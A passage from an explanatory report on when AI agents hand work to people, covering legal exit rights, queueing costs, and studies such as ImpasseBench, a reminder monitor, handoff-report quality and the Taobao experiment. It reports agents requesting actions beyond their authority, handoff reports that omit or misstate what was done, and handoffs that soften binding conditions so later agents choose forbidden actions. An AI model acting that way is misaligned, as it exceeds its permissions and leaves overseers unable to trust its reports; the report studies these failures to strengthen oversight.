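On the busy day, the shop spends $500 if it moves the threshold and $680 if it leaves it at 0.92, so moving it makes sense for the shop. But the agent then keeps a blurred photograph during the January sales that it would have passed to a clerk on a quiet Tuesday. The $50 also includes only the shop's losses. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly rejects loses $60 and may never learn that a clerk would have looked at it the week before.

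The firm also decides how many clerks to employ. If it cuts their number, each handoff takes up a larger share of the remaining clerks' time, so the threshold moves and fewer cases reach them. The queue then looks short enough to justify the cut. An auditor who can read the rule and its history could spot this, which is an advantage over a model's private judgment, but only if someone outside the firm has a reason to look. Reserving some case types for people regardless of the queue would limit the damage, since managers could not leave those cases to the agent on a busy day.

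### The case for an exit at any moment

Supporters of an unconditional exit would let the customer, rather than the firm, decide when to move from the agent to a person. A customer who asks for a person would get one without having to prove that the agent has failed. The dishwasher customer knew after the first voucher that more wouldn't help, and under this rule she could have pressed a button to reach a person.

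A customer can tell that she hasn't received a refund, but not that the agent has misquoted the warranty or given her an old phone number. If she is satisfied with a wrong answer, she won't ask for a person. Letting users ask for a person also doesn't help when an agent repairs software overnight with nobody in the conversation. Rules and supervisors are therefore still needed, even when users can easily reach a person.

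The other argument is about incentives. CustomerThink's *How Congress's Call Center Bill Will Reshape Contact Center´s AI Strategy* predicts that customers will choose to stay with good AI systems, while firms with poor ones will face more demand for staff and higher costs. In the shop whose agent fails 450 of every 1,000 customers, 150 of those customers reach a clerk and 300 give up when the button is hidden. If a clerk's time costs $3 a case, improving the agent so that it resolves 100 more cases saves the shop about $100, because only a third of those customers would have reached a clerk. If the button is visible and every customer the agent fails uses it, the same improvement saves $300.

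A shop with a hidden button still loses some of those 300 customers to competitors, so it already has some reason to improve. The incentive from an exit should matter most where customers can't easily switch providers, as with a water company.

### What the law requires

The oldest relevant right, in Article 22(3) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), applies to decisions rather than conversations. It lets people obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that Article 22 covers decisions that involve no human and have legal effects or significantly affect someone. An organisation may automate such a decision only if the person has expressly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or the law authorises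 it. Article 22(3) applies in the first two cases.

A bank that lets software refuse a loan would normally have to offer a review by a person. That requirement probably doesn't help the dishwasher customer, because a $640 refund may not count as significant, and an agent that keeps asking for photographs hasn't decided anything yet.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

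The EU's AI Act gives supervisors the power to intervene. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state, where the work can wait without further harm. These powers belong to the people whom the organisation assigns to oversight, not to customers or job applicants.

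The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, so an ordinary refund agent would not count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

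Spain gives customers a much stronger right to reach a person. *Ley 10/2025* (2025), published in the BOE, the official gazette, bans firms from offering only automated customer service. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person from its main menu and at any moment. That person has to reply in real time, and firms must answer 95% of such requests "on average" in under three minutes. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. Firms may not cut customers off because the wait is long.

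The law covers suppliers of water, energy, passenger transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other firms that sell to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Service hours must match business hours, which for online firms are the hours when customers can buy. A large online shop that takes orders overnight therefore seems to need staff on duty overnight to take complaints.

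Firms must also prove that they comply, and most need a yearly outside audit of their measurements, with an allowed error of 5%. This makes the exit easier to check than a promise on a website. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and CAEB, a business federation in the Balearic Islands, gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline for firms to adapt. It is too early to judge the results.

Banks and telecom companies follow the rules for their own sectors first. The same law lets a telecom company use automated answering, even for a customer whose phone has failed, as long as it guarantees a person as a last resort ("en última instancia"). Its customers have no right to a supervisor. Spain has thus adopted both positions, since a customer whose electricity has failed can leave the automated system immediately.

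The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a bill two U.S. senators introduced in July 2025, would require businesses that use AI for customer service to disclose this at the start of each conversation and, on request, transfer the customer "immediately" to a person located in the United States. Businesses would certify each year to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, whether they had complied. These requirements would apply to businesses of any size, so a shop run by one person would need someone available whenever its chatbot was on. The bill as introduced has a threshold of 50 call-centre employees, but only for its separate rules on moving jobs overseas.

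### Would customers flood the clerks?

If users can always ask for a person, some may do so with problems the agent could have solved in a minute. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports warnings from industry analysts that the bill might do more harm than good. Needless requests could be one source of harm, because they delay customers whom only a clerk can help.

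The worry is justified for a shop with no spare staff. The clerk in the dishwasher example can handle μ = 12 cases an hour and already receives λ = 11. An extra case delays everyone who arrives before the queue next clears. Under the queueing formula, a single needless request delays other customers by a total of λ / (μ − λ)², or 11 hours. If one more customer an hour asked for a person, the queue would grow without limit.

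With three clerks, the same needless request adds about half a minute in total to other customers' waits. The next table shows how many clerks are needed to answer 95% of requests within three minutes, if requests arrive at random and take five minutes each on average.

| Requests an hour | Clerks needed | Share answered within three minutes | Share of time clerks are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 98% | 31% |
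| 22 | 4 | 96% | 46% |
| 33 | 5 | 95% | 55% |
| 1,100 | 96 | 96% | 95% |

The first step is expensive because the shop goes from one clerk to three. After that, the shop needs only two more clerks even if requests triple. A surge in requests is therefore much less dangerous to a firm that already has enough staff to answer quickly. A right to leave the agent also means little without a limit on the wait.

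Spain's limit is vague. If "on average" means that the typical wait must be under three minutes, two clerks would be enough for 11 requests an hour. The average wait would be 80 seconds, although 15% of customers would wait longer than three minutes.

The last row supports Spain's decision to exempt most small firms. The small shop pays three clerks who are idle more than two thirds of the time, unless they can do other work between chats, such as packing boxes. A company with a hundred times as many requests needs only 32 times as many clerks, and they are busy nearly all day.

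Supporters of the exit also dispute the assumption that everyone will use it. People who expect to get trapped have a good reason to avoid the agent from the start, and an easy way out removes that reason. Suppose the agent takes two minutes and solves half of all problems, while the queue for a person takes 15 minutes. A customer who can leave at will faces an average of 2 + 0.5 × 15 = 9.5 minutes if she tries the agent first, which is less than the wait to speak to a person directly. If leaving takes another 12 minutes of photographs and vouchers, the average rises to 2 + 0.5 × (12 + 15) = 15.5 minutes, and she would do better to phone.

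Real customers may not value their time this way, and even if they do, the reply is only half right. If a person answers within three minutes, trying the agent first takes 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 minutes, so a customer in a hurry will ask for the person straight away. Spain requires both an easy exit, which makes the agent more attractive, and a short queue, which makes it less attractive. This puts pressure on firms to offer agents that are quick as well as competent.

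A shop could reduce this conflict by holding the customer's place in the queue while she tries the agent, much as the purchasing agent kept searching while its question was pending. Her average wait would then be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 minutes, shorter than if she ignored the agent. Half the time, no clerk would be needed.

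## Do agents stop when they are stuck, and report what they leave behind?

The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested often failed to notice missing information. A missing requirement is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong at the moment the agent guesses. When an agent's edit is blocked, the agent gets an error message, so this should be the easiest kind of obstacle for it to recognise and hand over.

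Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to test whether agents stop when they are stuck. It distinguishes two timing errors. A premature handoff happens before the agent has tried reasonable steps that could have worked. Over-persistence means continuing after the evidence shows that only outside help can restore progress.

### Marking the step at which an agent should know

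The researchers took 102 repair tasks that an agent could solve, from ten collections of Python code, and broke the working environment in twelve ways.

| Kind of obstacle | Number | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent has no permission to change the faulty file | Check for a permitted way round, then ask for outside help |
| Limit on checking | 3 | The agent can't read the tests | Save the repair and say that it is unverified |
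| Temporary fault | 2 | The service that runs commands refuses two calls, then recovers | Try again |
| Mismatch | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

Eight models attempted these tasks with two sets of tools, for a total of 19,371 runs. Each run had a limit of 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of the runs with no obstacle or a temporary one to finish.

A single error rarely proves that an agent is stuck. The researchers therefore wrote a card for each obstacle, which the agent never sees, with the evidence that would establish it. A program reads the record of the run and finds the first step t at which three conditions hold:

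F(t) ≥ k, D(t) = 1 and R(t) = 1

F(t) is the length of the longest unbroken run of the expected failure so far, and k is the length the card requires. D(t) becomes 1 when the agent has seen the cause of the failure. R(t) becomes 1 when a required recovery attempt has failed, and is 1 from the start if the card requires none.

For a protected file, k is 1. If the computer blocks the agent's edit at step 4, and the agent lists the file at step 5 and sees that it belongs to the administrator, the evidence is sufficient at step 5. For a missing software package, the evidence is sufficient only after the agent has also tried and failed to install it. For a lost connection to the service that runs commands, k is 3, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two failures.

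The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and an agent that passes one may still have other ways to complete the task. A careful engineer might well keep looking for another five minutes. The benchmark is informative because many agents continued for far longer than that.

### What agents did with the evidence

With the basic tools, an agent could run commands, edit files and end the task. When ending the task, it could report that it had been unable to verify its work, which gave it an honest way to stop. In the second set-up, it also had an escalation tool and instructions to use it for lasting problems it couldn't fix. Calling the tool ended the run and filed a handoff report.

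| Runs with a lasting barrier | Basic tools | With escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average number of further calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Ran out of steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The table covers 4,271 matched pairs of runs in which agents collected sufficient evidence both times. This excludes few runs, because even with the basic tools, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of all runs with a lasting barrier.

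So these agents had the information and kept going. The escalation tool more than halved the effort they spent after finding the obstacle, though it did not help them find it sooner. Chen and colleagues did not test the tool separately from the instructions that came with it, so much of the reduction might have come from a sentence telling the agent that an unfinished task is acceptable.

Over-persistence can also be a safety problem. Some agents requested actions they had no authority to take, in 3.9% of runs with the basic tools and 0.7% of runs with the escalation tool. These requests always came after the evidence was sufficient.

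The averages conceal very different habits.

| Model | Further calls, basic tools | Ran out of steps, basic tools | Ran out of steps, escalation tool | Asked for help, escalation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
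| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

Skill at repairing code doesn't explain these differences. On tasks without obstacles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 70.6%, but Gemini ran out of steps in two out of five runs and Terra never did.

The smaller Qwen model stopped in good time but rarely asked for anything. It usually closed the task with a note that it had not verified the work. The note is honest, but it doesn't start a handoff, so in a company the repair would stay undone until somebody happened to read it.

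One of the six lasting barriers, a missing software package, may not be a lasting barrier. In 264 runs with a missing package, agents with the escalation tool asked for help twice. Many of the agents that didn't ask weren't stuck, since in a later experiment the smaller Qwen model completed at least 46 of 100 such repairs without asking anyone. The missing package accounts for only about 6% of the comparisons, so excluding it would hardly change the overall results.

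### Handing over too soon

The escalation tool also led some agents to give up on faults that would have cleared. In 816 runs where the service refused two calls and then recovered, agents escalated ten times and submitted no repair in any of those ten runs. Nine of the ten used GPT-5.6 Terra. Across both temporary faults, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Repairs fell from 143 to 130 out of 204, so nine premature handoffs can't account for the whole drop, and Terra would probably have failed some of those nine tasks anyway. The drop also did not pass the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, and the change across all eight models together was within the range of chance. But all nine handoffs came from the 15 runs in which the first refusal blocked an edit, rather than the 87 in which it blocked an ordinary command.

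In ImpasseBench a handoff ends the run, so a premature one looks worse than it would if a colleague could reply "try again" and the agent carried on. But needless handoffs can still take up much of a team's attention if temporary faults are common. Suppose Terra meets 100 brief outages for every ten lasting barriers. At the benchmark's rates, it would send people about nine needless cases along with nine real ones. We can't tell from ImpasseBench whether that ratio of outages to barriers is realistic, because the researchers inserted each obstacle as often as the tasks allowed.

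### A monitor that reminds the agent

Chen and colleagues added an external monitor for the smaller Qwen model, which mostly ignored the escalation tool. The monitor is an ordinary program that reads the agent's commands and their results. When it sees, for example, a refused edit, an administrator's name on the file and a refused permission change, it combines these in a reminder to the agent. The agent also gets a report form with the error messages and attempted commands already filled in. It still decides whether to continue or escalate.

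The researchers tested the monitor on 102 tasks they had not used to design it, with five lasting barriers each. If the agent escalated, a script removed the obstacle and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

| Obstacle (102 pairs of runs each) | Asked for help, without and with monitor | Completed repairs, without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source file can't be changed | 4, 79 | 2, 43 |
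| Source file can't be read | 12, 51 | 4, 26 |
| Read-only file system | 2, 14 | 0, 7 |
| Full disk | 3, 14 | 1, 9 |
| Service that runs commands lost early | 62, 59 | 32, 26 |
| All five | 16.3%, 42.5% | 7.6%, 21.8% |

Most of the gain came from cases where the agent could not read or change a file. The monitor brought no improvement when a service was lost, a case where it gives no reminder because it can't tell a lasting outage from a short one.

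Once the agent got help, it completed repairs about as often as it did on tasks with no obstacle. Of the 217 monitored runs in which it escalated, 111 (51%) ended in a completed repair. The repairs it lost were mostly in runs where it never asked for help.

The monitor gave no false alarms on 149 tasks without an obstacle, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The researchers had also set a stricter condition in advance, that success on these tasks must not fall. The monitor did not meet it, because success was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it, and the sample was too small to rule out a larger drop. However, the monitor is very unlikely to have caused any drop, because it gave no reminders in these runs.

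The script removed the obstacles instantly and always as requested, so a firm with human helpers should expect fewer completed repairs. Even with the monitor, the agent did not ask for help in 57% of the blocked runs.

### What the reports left out

Stopping helps little if the next person can't tell what has happened, so Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 of the handoff reports from the main experiment.

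The model rated 74.1% of the reports sufficient for someone to act on. It rated the other 25.9% as needing an important clarification, and none as useless. Almost every report fully described the obstacle, the request and the condition for resuming. In 35.7%, the account of the agent's progress was incomplete, so the reader could not be sure what the agent had changed, what remained to be done or whether anybody had tested the changes.

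The form probably explains much of this gap. It had fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the recovery attempts and the help needed, but none for completed and unfinished work. The agents filled in those fields but often didn't report which work was done and which remained. Adding a field would be a simple remedy, but the researchers recommend it without having tested it.

The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the eight models in the experiment. Although it was not told which model wrote each report, it rated 92.1% of its own reports sufficient, the highest share of any model, compared with 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. Terra's reports may be better, or the judge may be biased toward its own writing style. No human readers checked the ratings.

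The judge also saw only the task and the report, so it could not check whether the report was true. The monitor experiment included a stricter check, which required, among other things, that the quoted errors and attempted commands appear in the record of the run. Without the monitor, none of the smaller Qwen model's 83 handoffs passed. With the monitor, which filled in those facts from the record, 108 of 217 passed. The Terra judge had rated 86.9% of the same model's reports sufficient. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the stricter check also covered the timing of the handoff. Still, a report can evidently read well and be a poor record of the run.

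### How a "must" becomes a "maybe"

A report can include the right fact and still mislead. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conditions that become less binding as one agent passes them to another. In each of 1,296 trials, a first agent saw the full record and correctly identified something that forbade an action, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff for a third agent, which chose what to do without seeing the underlying policy.

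In one case, a company wants to send a summary about a vendor before a deadline. Its policy requires a security review first, and nobody has given the approval. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it "a formality that will be completed after".

| Part of the condition | What the first agent found | What the handoff conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Do not send | The approval shouldn't hold up the deadline |
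| Prerequisite | Security approval, still missing | A formality for later |
| Owner | Whoever can give that approval | Nobody in particular |
| Fallback | Request the approval | Send the summary |

The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway. A search for the word "approval" would have found a match at every stage.

When the handoff passed the condition on directly, the condition always kept its force and no agent chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for someone later in the chain to resolve, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of trials and the third agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. After several rounds of summary, the figures were 97.2% and 31.9%. One light summary weakened a quarter of the conditions without leading to any forbidden action, so a check on the final action alone would have missed the weakened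 conditions.

Sun and colleagues then tested repairs on 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, giving each to two agents. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time before the repairs, and never did so once all four parts were restored. In a related comparison, restoring only the word that marked the condition as a stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the prerequisite, which tells the agent what is missing, reduced them to 73.4%.

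The rates don't describe ordinary summaries, because many of the handoffs were written under instructions designed to weaken the condition by stressing a deadline or repeating that the risk was low. The third agent was also told to trust the handoff and not to let a mere caveat stop it, so it had little reason to hold back once the condition had become a caveat. Results also varied widely between models. Across all types of handoff, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of trials when it reasoned first.

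Telling the third agent to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were as bad as before. This supports the case for limits outside the model. The payment tool in the dishwasher case rejects $640 regardless of what is in the report, but the clerk and anyone who reads the report after her have no such protection.

### What a good handoff report contains

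Experiments in which one agent takes over from another give some idea of how much a record of progress helps. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs and gave the unfinished work to a successor. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the full log, a free-form summary or a note with fixed fields.

A record of any kind reduced the successor's median number of actions and results by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the type of record. It had less effect on whether the successor solved the task, with gains of 1 to 15 percentage points. With notes or summaries, the gains for two of the three models could have been due to chance. The main effect of a missing record was extra work, because the successor had to work out again what the first agent already knew.

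The full log saved the most effort, but a person could hardly use it. It added about 80,000 characters to the successor's instructions, while the note added fewer than 3,000. A person reading 240 words a minute would need nearly an hour to read the log and about two minutes to read the note.

What a handoff record includes affects how well the next agent does, even when length is equal. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, compared the last part of a conversation with an organised record of the same length, which set out facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. They tested, among other things, whether the next agent kept to earlier decisions and avoided repeating finished work. Claude Sonnet 5 met every requirement in 41.1% of tasks with the recent conversation and 50.2% with the organised record. The complete history raised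 this only to 52.1%. Average scores were higher with the organised record for five of the six models, but lower for Kimi K2.

Software can supply some of this content better than the agent that did the work. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combined people's handover notes with computer logs of the same work. The researchers estimated that the combined reports would spare a successor more searching than either source alone. The logs showed exactly what had happened, and the notes added strategy that the logs didn't record. The study covered only 13 cases, and nobody actually took over the work.

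For the cracked dishwasher, a report that follows these findings might look like this:

| Item | Content | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The payment tool rejected a $640 refund; the agent's limit is $200 | Log |
| Work done | Photographs show the crack; the customer declined $200 and a voucher | Agent, checked against the log |
| Work left | No refund paid, no courier booked | Log |
| Verified | Order and price match; nobody has confirmed a collection date | Log and agent |
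| Condition | STOP: pay nothing above $200 until a refund clerk approves; hold the case meanwhile | Written rule, copied word for word |
| Help needed | Approve or refuse $640 | Agent |
| Resume when | The order shows the clerk's decision | Written rule |

The fifth line contains all four parts that Sun and colleagues restored. It should come from the rule itself, because a summary might turn "until a refund clerk approves" into "approval pending".

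Even a complete report may not be understood. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, note that several current products pass the conversation or a summary to a human employee, but their documentation describes no check that the employee has understood it. They propose asking the receiving team to explain the scope of the work and name the open questions before relying on the handover. This would be excessive for a routine handover, but perhaps sensible for a half-finished change to a payment system. The proposal has not been tested in a trial.

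### Stops and interruptions in ordinary use

Agents in laboratory tests meet far more obstacles than agents at work, and usually have nobody to talk to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers everyday use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

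Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counted the times its agent stopped, but can't tell how often it should have stopped and didn't. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with ImpasseBench, where Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 ran out of steps in 90% of blocked runs.

The reasons for stopping differ as well. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Only 12% concerned missing credentials or access, the reason most similar to the obstacles in ImpasseBench. Claude itself classified these reasons.

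The interruptions are weak evidence that agents persist too long. In 17% of them, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. If that share holds for both new and experienced users, it amounts to roughly 1% of all turns. The true rate of over-persistence could be lower, because some of those agents were merely slow, or higher, because users who were away couldn't interrupt.

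### What would decide between the views

People who want the agent to decide are right that it gets the evidence early, at least when the obstacle produces an error message. But they also assume the agent will use that evidence, and several of these models didn't until somebody gave them a tool and told them to stop. A program that read the same record could often recognise the obstacle too, and its reminder more than doubled the handoffs from a model that seldom handed work off. For obstacles like these, the best arrangement so far is for software to point out the evidence and the agent to explain the case. A missing requirement produces no error message, so the program would have nothing to read.

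ImpasseBench had no users, so none of this tests the view that users should decide. It also didn't test a rule that forces a handoff, because the monitor only reminded the agent, and only one model received its reminders.

The results may also soon be out of date. The benchmark includes only one Anthropic model, the small Haiku 4.5, and none of the current leaders (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). The two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, so over-persistence may already be declining in some model families. Terra's premature handoffs suggest that newer models could have the opposite fault.

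A better test would randomly assign the same real tasks to four arrangements: the agent decides when to hand off, a monitor reminds it, a rule forces the handoff, or the user can call a person at any time. Obstacles, including brief outages, would need to occur as often as they do at work. Employees would receive the reports, and researchers would measure the employees' time and the time until work resumed. Engineers would also need to read a random sample of the runs in which nobody asked for help, because handoffs and interruptions don't show how many stuck cases went unnoticed.

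## What it costs to hand a case over too late or too early

When a coding agent persists too long, it mostly wastes computing time, but when a customer-service agent does, the customer has to sit through it. The field experiment on Taobao by Wang and colleagues provides the best available evidence of how this affects the customer and the worker who takes over.

Taobao employs about 38,000 remote gig workers to answer customers, and pays them by the chat. In August 2024 it randomly assigned 647 of them to two groups. Both groups worked as usual for two weeks. Then, for 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI agent while 345 worked without one. Together they handled 680,676 chats.

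The agent took only standard problems, about 6% of chats. Each of its chats had a designated worker, who could watch it and take over while also answering other customers. One program monitored the chat for frustration or doubts about the service, and another for requests beyond the agent's abilities. If either raised an alarm, the designated worker took over. The customer didn't join a new queue, so the results mostly reflect what happened before the handoff and how well the worker recovered from it.

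For chats of the kind the agent could take, customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, and chats became about 15% shorter. The retrial rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but in an hour-by-hour analysis the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Because Taobao assigned the workers at random, these are reliable estimates of the combined effect of the agent and its supervision.

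### Four ways a chat could go

Wang and colleagues then divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and how they reached a person. They matched each chat with one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The pairs were alike in the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the records of the customer and the worker.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Retrial rate (percentage points) | Rating (points out of 5) |
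|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4* | −0.007* |
| Program detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2* | −0.524 |
| No handoff | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6* | −0.858 |

*Differences from matched chats that people handled alone. An asterisk marks a difference that is not significant at the 5% level.*

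The durations in the table differ from those in the paper because the paper wrongly treats its regression coefficients as percentage changes. The regression estimates the change in the natural logarithm of duration, so a coefficient b multiplies the duration by e^b. For chats with no handoff, b is −0.646 and e^−0.646 is 0.524, which means a fall of about 48%, but the paper reports 64.6%. The error is small for small coefficients, but the paper also reports a 40.8% increase after frustration instead of 50%.

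Technical handoffs took longer than chats handled entirely by a person, but customers rated them as highly and came back no more often. In an example chat from the study, a customer had paid 653 and got 598 back. The agent assured her that the refund had gone through correctly. A worker then took over, found a service fee that the refund had not included, and returned the rest.

Handoffs after customers became frustrated had poor results on every measure, but there were few of them. Weighting each group's change in rating by its share gives an average loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. Chats with no handoff account for two thirds of that loss. Handoffs after frustration account for less than a fifth, so most of the loss would remain even if those customers' ratings did not fall at all.

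Customers disliked the chats with no handoff but did not come back more often, which is puzzling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent solved the problems as well as a person would have, but that customers disliked how it talked. That is plausible, though retrials don't include customers who gave up, and some chats may have been short because the customer left.

If the agent did solve those problems, handing them to a worker would normally count as premature, yet it might have raised ratings by more than 0.8 points. Workers actively spent about four minutes on an average chat, so each handover would take roughly that much of a worker's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the firm values a customer's opinion of the chat when the agent would have solved her problem anyway.

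### Did late takeovers cause the damage?

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results after frustration largely to timing. They argue that by the time the program detected the frustration, the customer's anger had set in and the worker saw little hope of repairing the conversation. Supervisors who stepped in by choice did so earlier, and their results suffered less.

Some of the evidence fits. Customers who became frustrated had not started out angrier than others. Their first messages scored 1.73 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), compared with 1.84 in the technical group, so something went wrong during the chat. The program also tended to detect frustration late in a chat, while technical handoffs and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier.

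But Taobao randomised workers, not the type or timing of handoff, so the four groups contain different customers with different problems. Payment questions made up 73% of the chats with no handoff and 41% of those with a technical handoff. Supervisors could also have picked chats that looked easy to save.

Matching on the first message doesn't remove this problem, because the groups depend on what happened later. Suppose one customer in ten gets annoyed whoever answers and gives a rating of 2, while the others give 4, and their first messages all look the same. A program that detects annoyance selects only the annoyed customers, whose ratings average 2, but the matched chats include both kinds of customer and average 3.8. The comparison would show a loss of 1.8 points even if the agent had done no harm.

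The difference in ratings between early and late takeovers is also less certain than it looks in the table. The estimate for frustrated customers comes from 446 rated chats, including the matched ones, and the estimate for supervisors' interventions comes from 418. The two losses differ by 0.40 points, with a standard error of about 0.26 if the estimates are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in retrials, 9.2 percentage points, is much too large to be due to chance.

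Who left a rating also matters, because people who rate a bad chat may be angrier than those who don't, which would exaggerate the loss. Customers rated about 17% of all chats in the experiment, but 23% of those in the frustrated group and its matches combined. If the matched customers rated at the usual 17%, about 30% of the frustrated ones did.

Timing also doesn't explain why supervisors' interventions lost half a point and technical handoffs lost nothing, since both came early. The type of problem may matter as much as the timing. Perhaps the interventions did worse because supervisors were responding to chats that were already going wrong, while technical handoffs often came when a customer had simply changed the subject.

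### Did the workers give up?

Wang and colleagues also argue that workers tried less hard once a customer was angry. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu explains that workers know how hard it is to turn such a conversation around.

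| After the worker took over | Technical | Frustration | Supervisor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Rounds of conversation with the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Average delay before a reply (seconds) | 20.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| Asking for information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
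| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The worker's share of the conversation is the most striking number but a poor measure of effort. If the agent talks for longer before the handoff, the worker's share falls even if she does as much as usual. The averages imply roughly 6.7 rounds with the agent in frustrated chats and 2.9 in technical ones. Even if workers had put in the full 5.5 rounds with frustrated customers, their share would have been only about 45%.

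The other differences are mostly small. Workers sent one fewer message and took a second longer to reply than in technical handoffs. Initiative fell more substantially, from 58% to 44% of chats. A language model scored this and the other qualities of the workers' messages, and its scores agreed well with those of two research assistants on a sample of 500 chats. But even this drop doesn't necessarily mean that workers had given up, because angry customers may give them fewer chances to explain and follow up.

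Pay could have contributed. Taobao multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus for the chats they handled alone. For chats the agent could take, the paper describes pay by volume and mentions no such bonus. If there was none, a worker with three chats open had good reason to spend her effort elsewhere. That would apply to every chat she took over from the agent, but it might matter most when the customer was furious and success looked unlikely.

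### A benefit for other customers

The same workers also did slightly better in chats that the agent took no part in. Their ratings in these chats rose by 0.091 points, and the chats were 1.8% shorter. Workers who supervised the agent switched away from these customers less often and spent six seconds less per chat attending to something else, out of an average of more than three minutes.

These gains went to customers who didn't deal with the agent, while most of the harm fell on the few who did. The gains are tiny per chat, but chats without the agent made up 94% of the total. Weighted by volume, they add 0.086 points to the average rating, while the agent's chats subtract 0.024. The experiment's direct estimate for all chats was a rise of 0.055 points, which could be chance.

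A theoretical model by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, allows for a similar effect. In their numerical examples, a firm that adds a chatbot may do better to keep its staff and let them spend longer on each customer before passing the customer on than to cut staff. At Taobao, though, the quality bonus could also explain the effect, since it gave workers a reason to put any spare attention into the chats that earned it.

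### Specialised or mixed supervisors

Taobao's supervisors watched the agent while also answering their own customers. A firm could instead have some workers only watch the agent and take over from it. They might notice trouble sooner because they would have no other customers to answer. But they would spend their days dealing with customers the agent had already annoyed, and Lu asks who would want such a job. She suggests extra training, incentives and recognition. These specialists would also stop handling cases from start to finish, so they could lose the skills they need to take over, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

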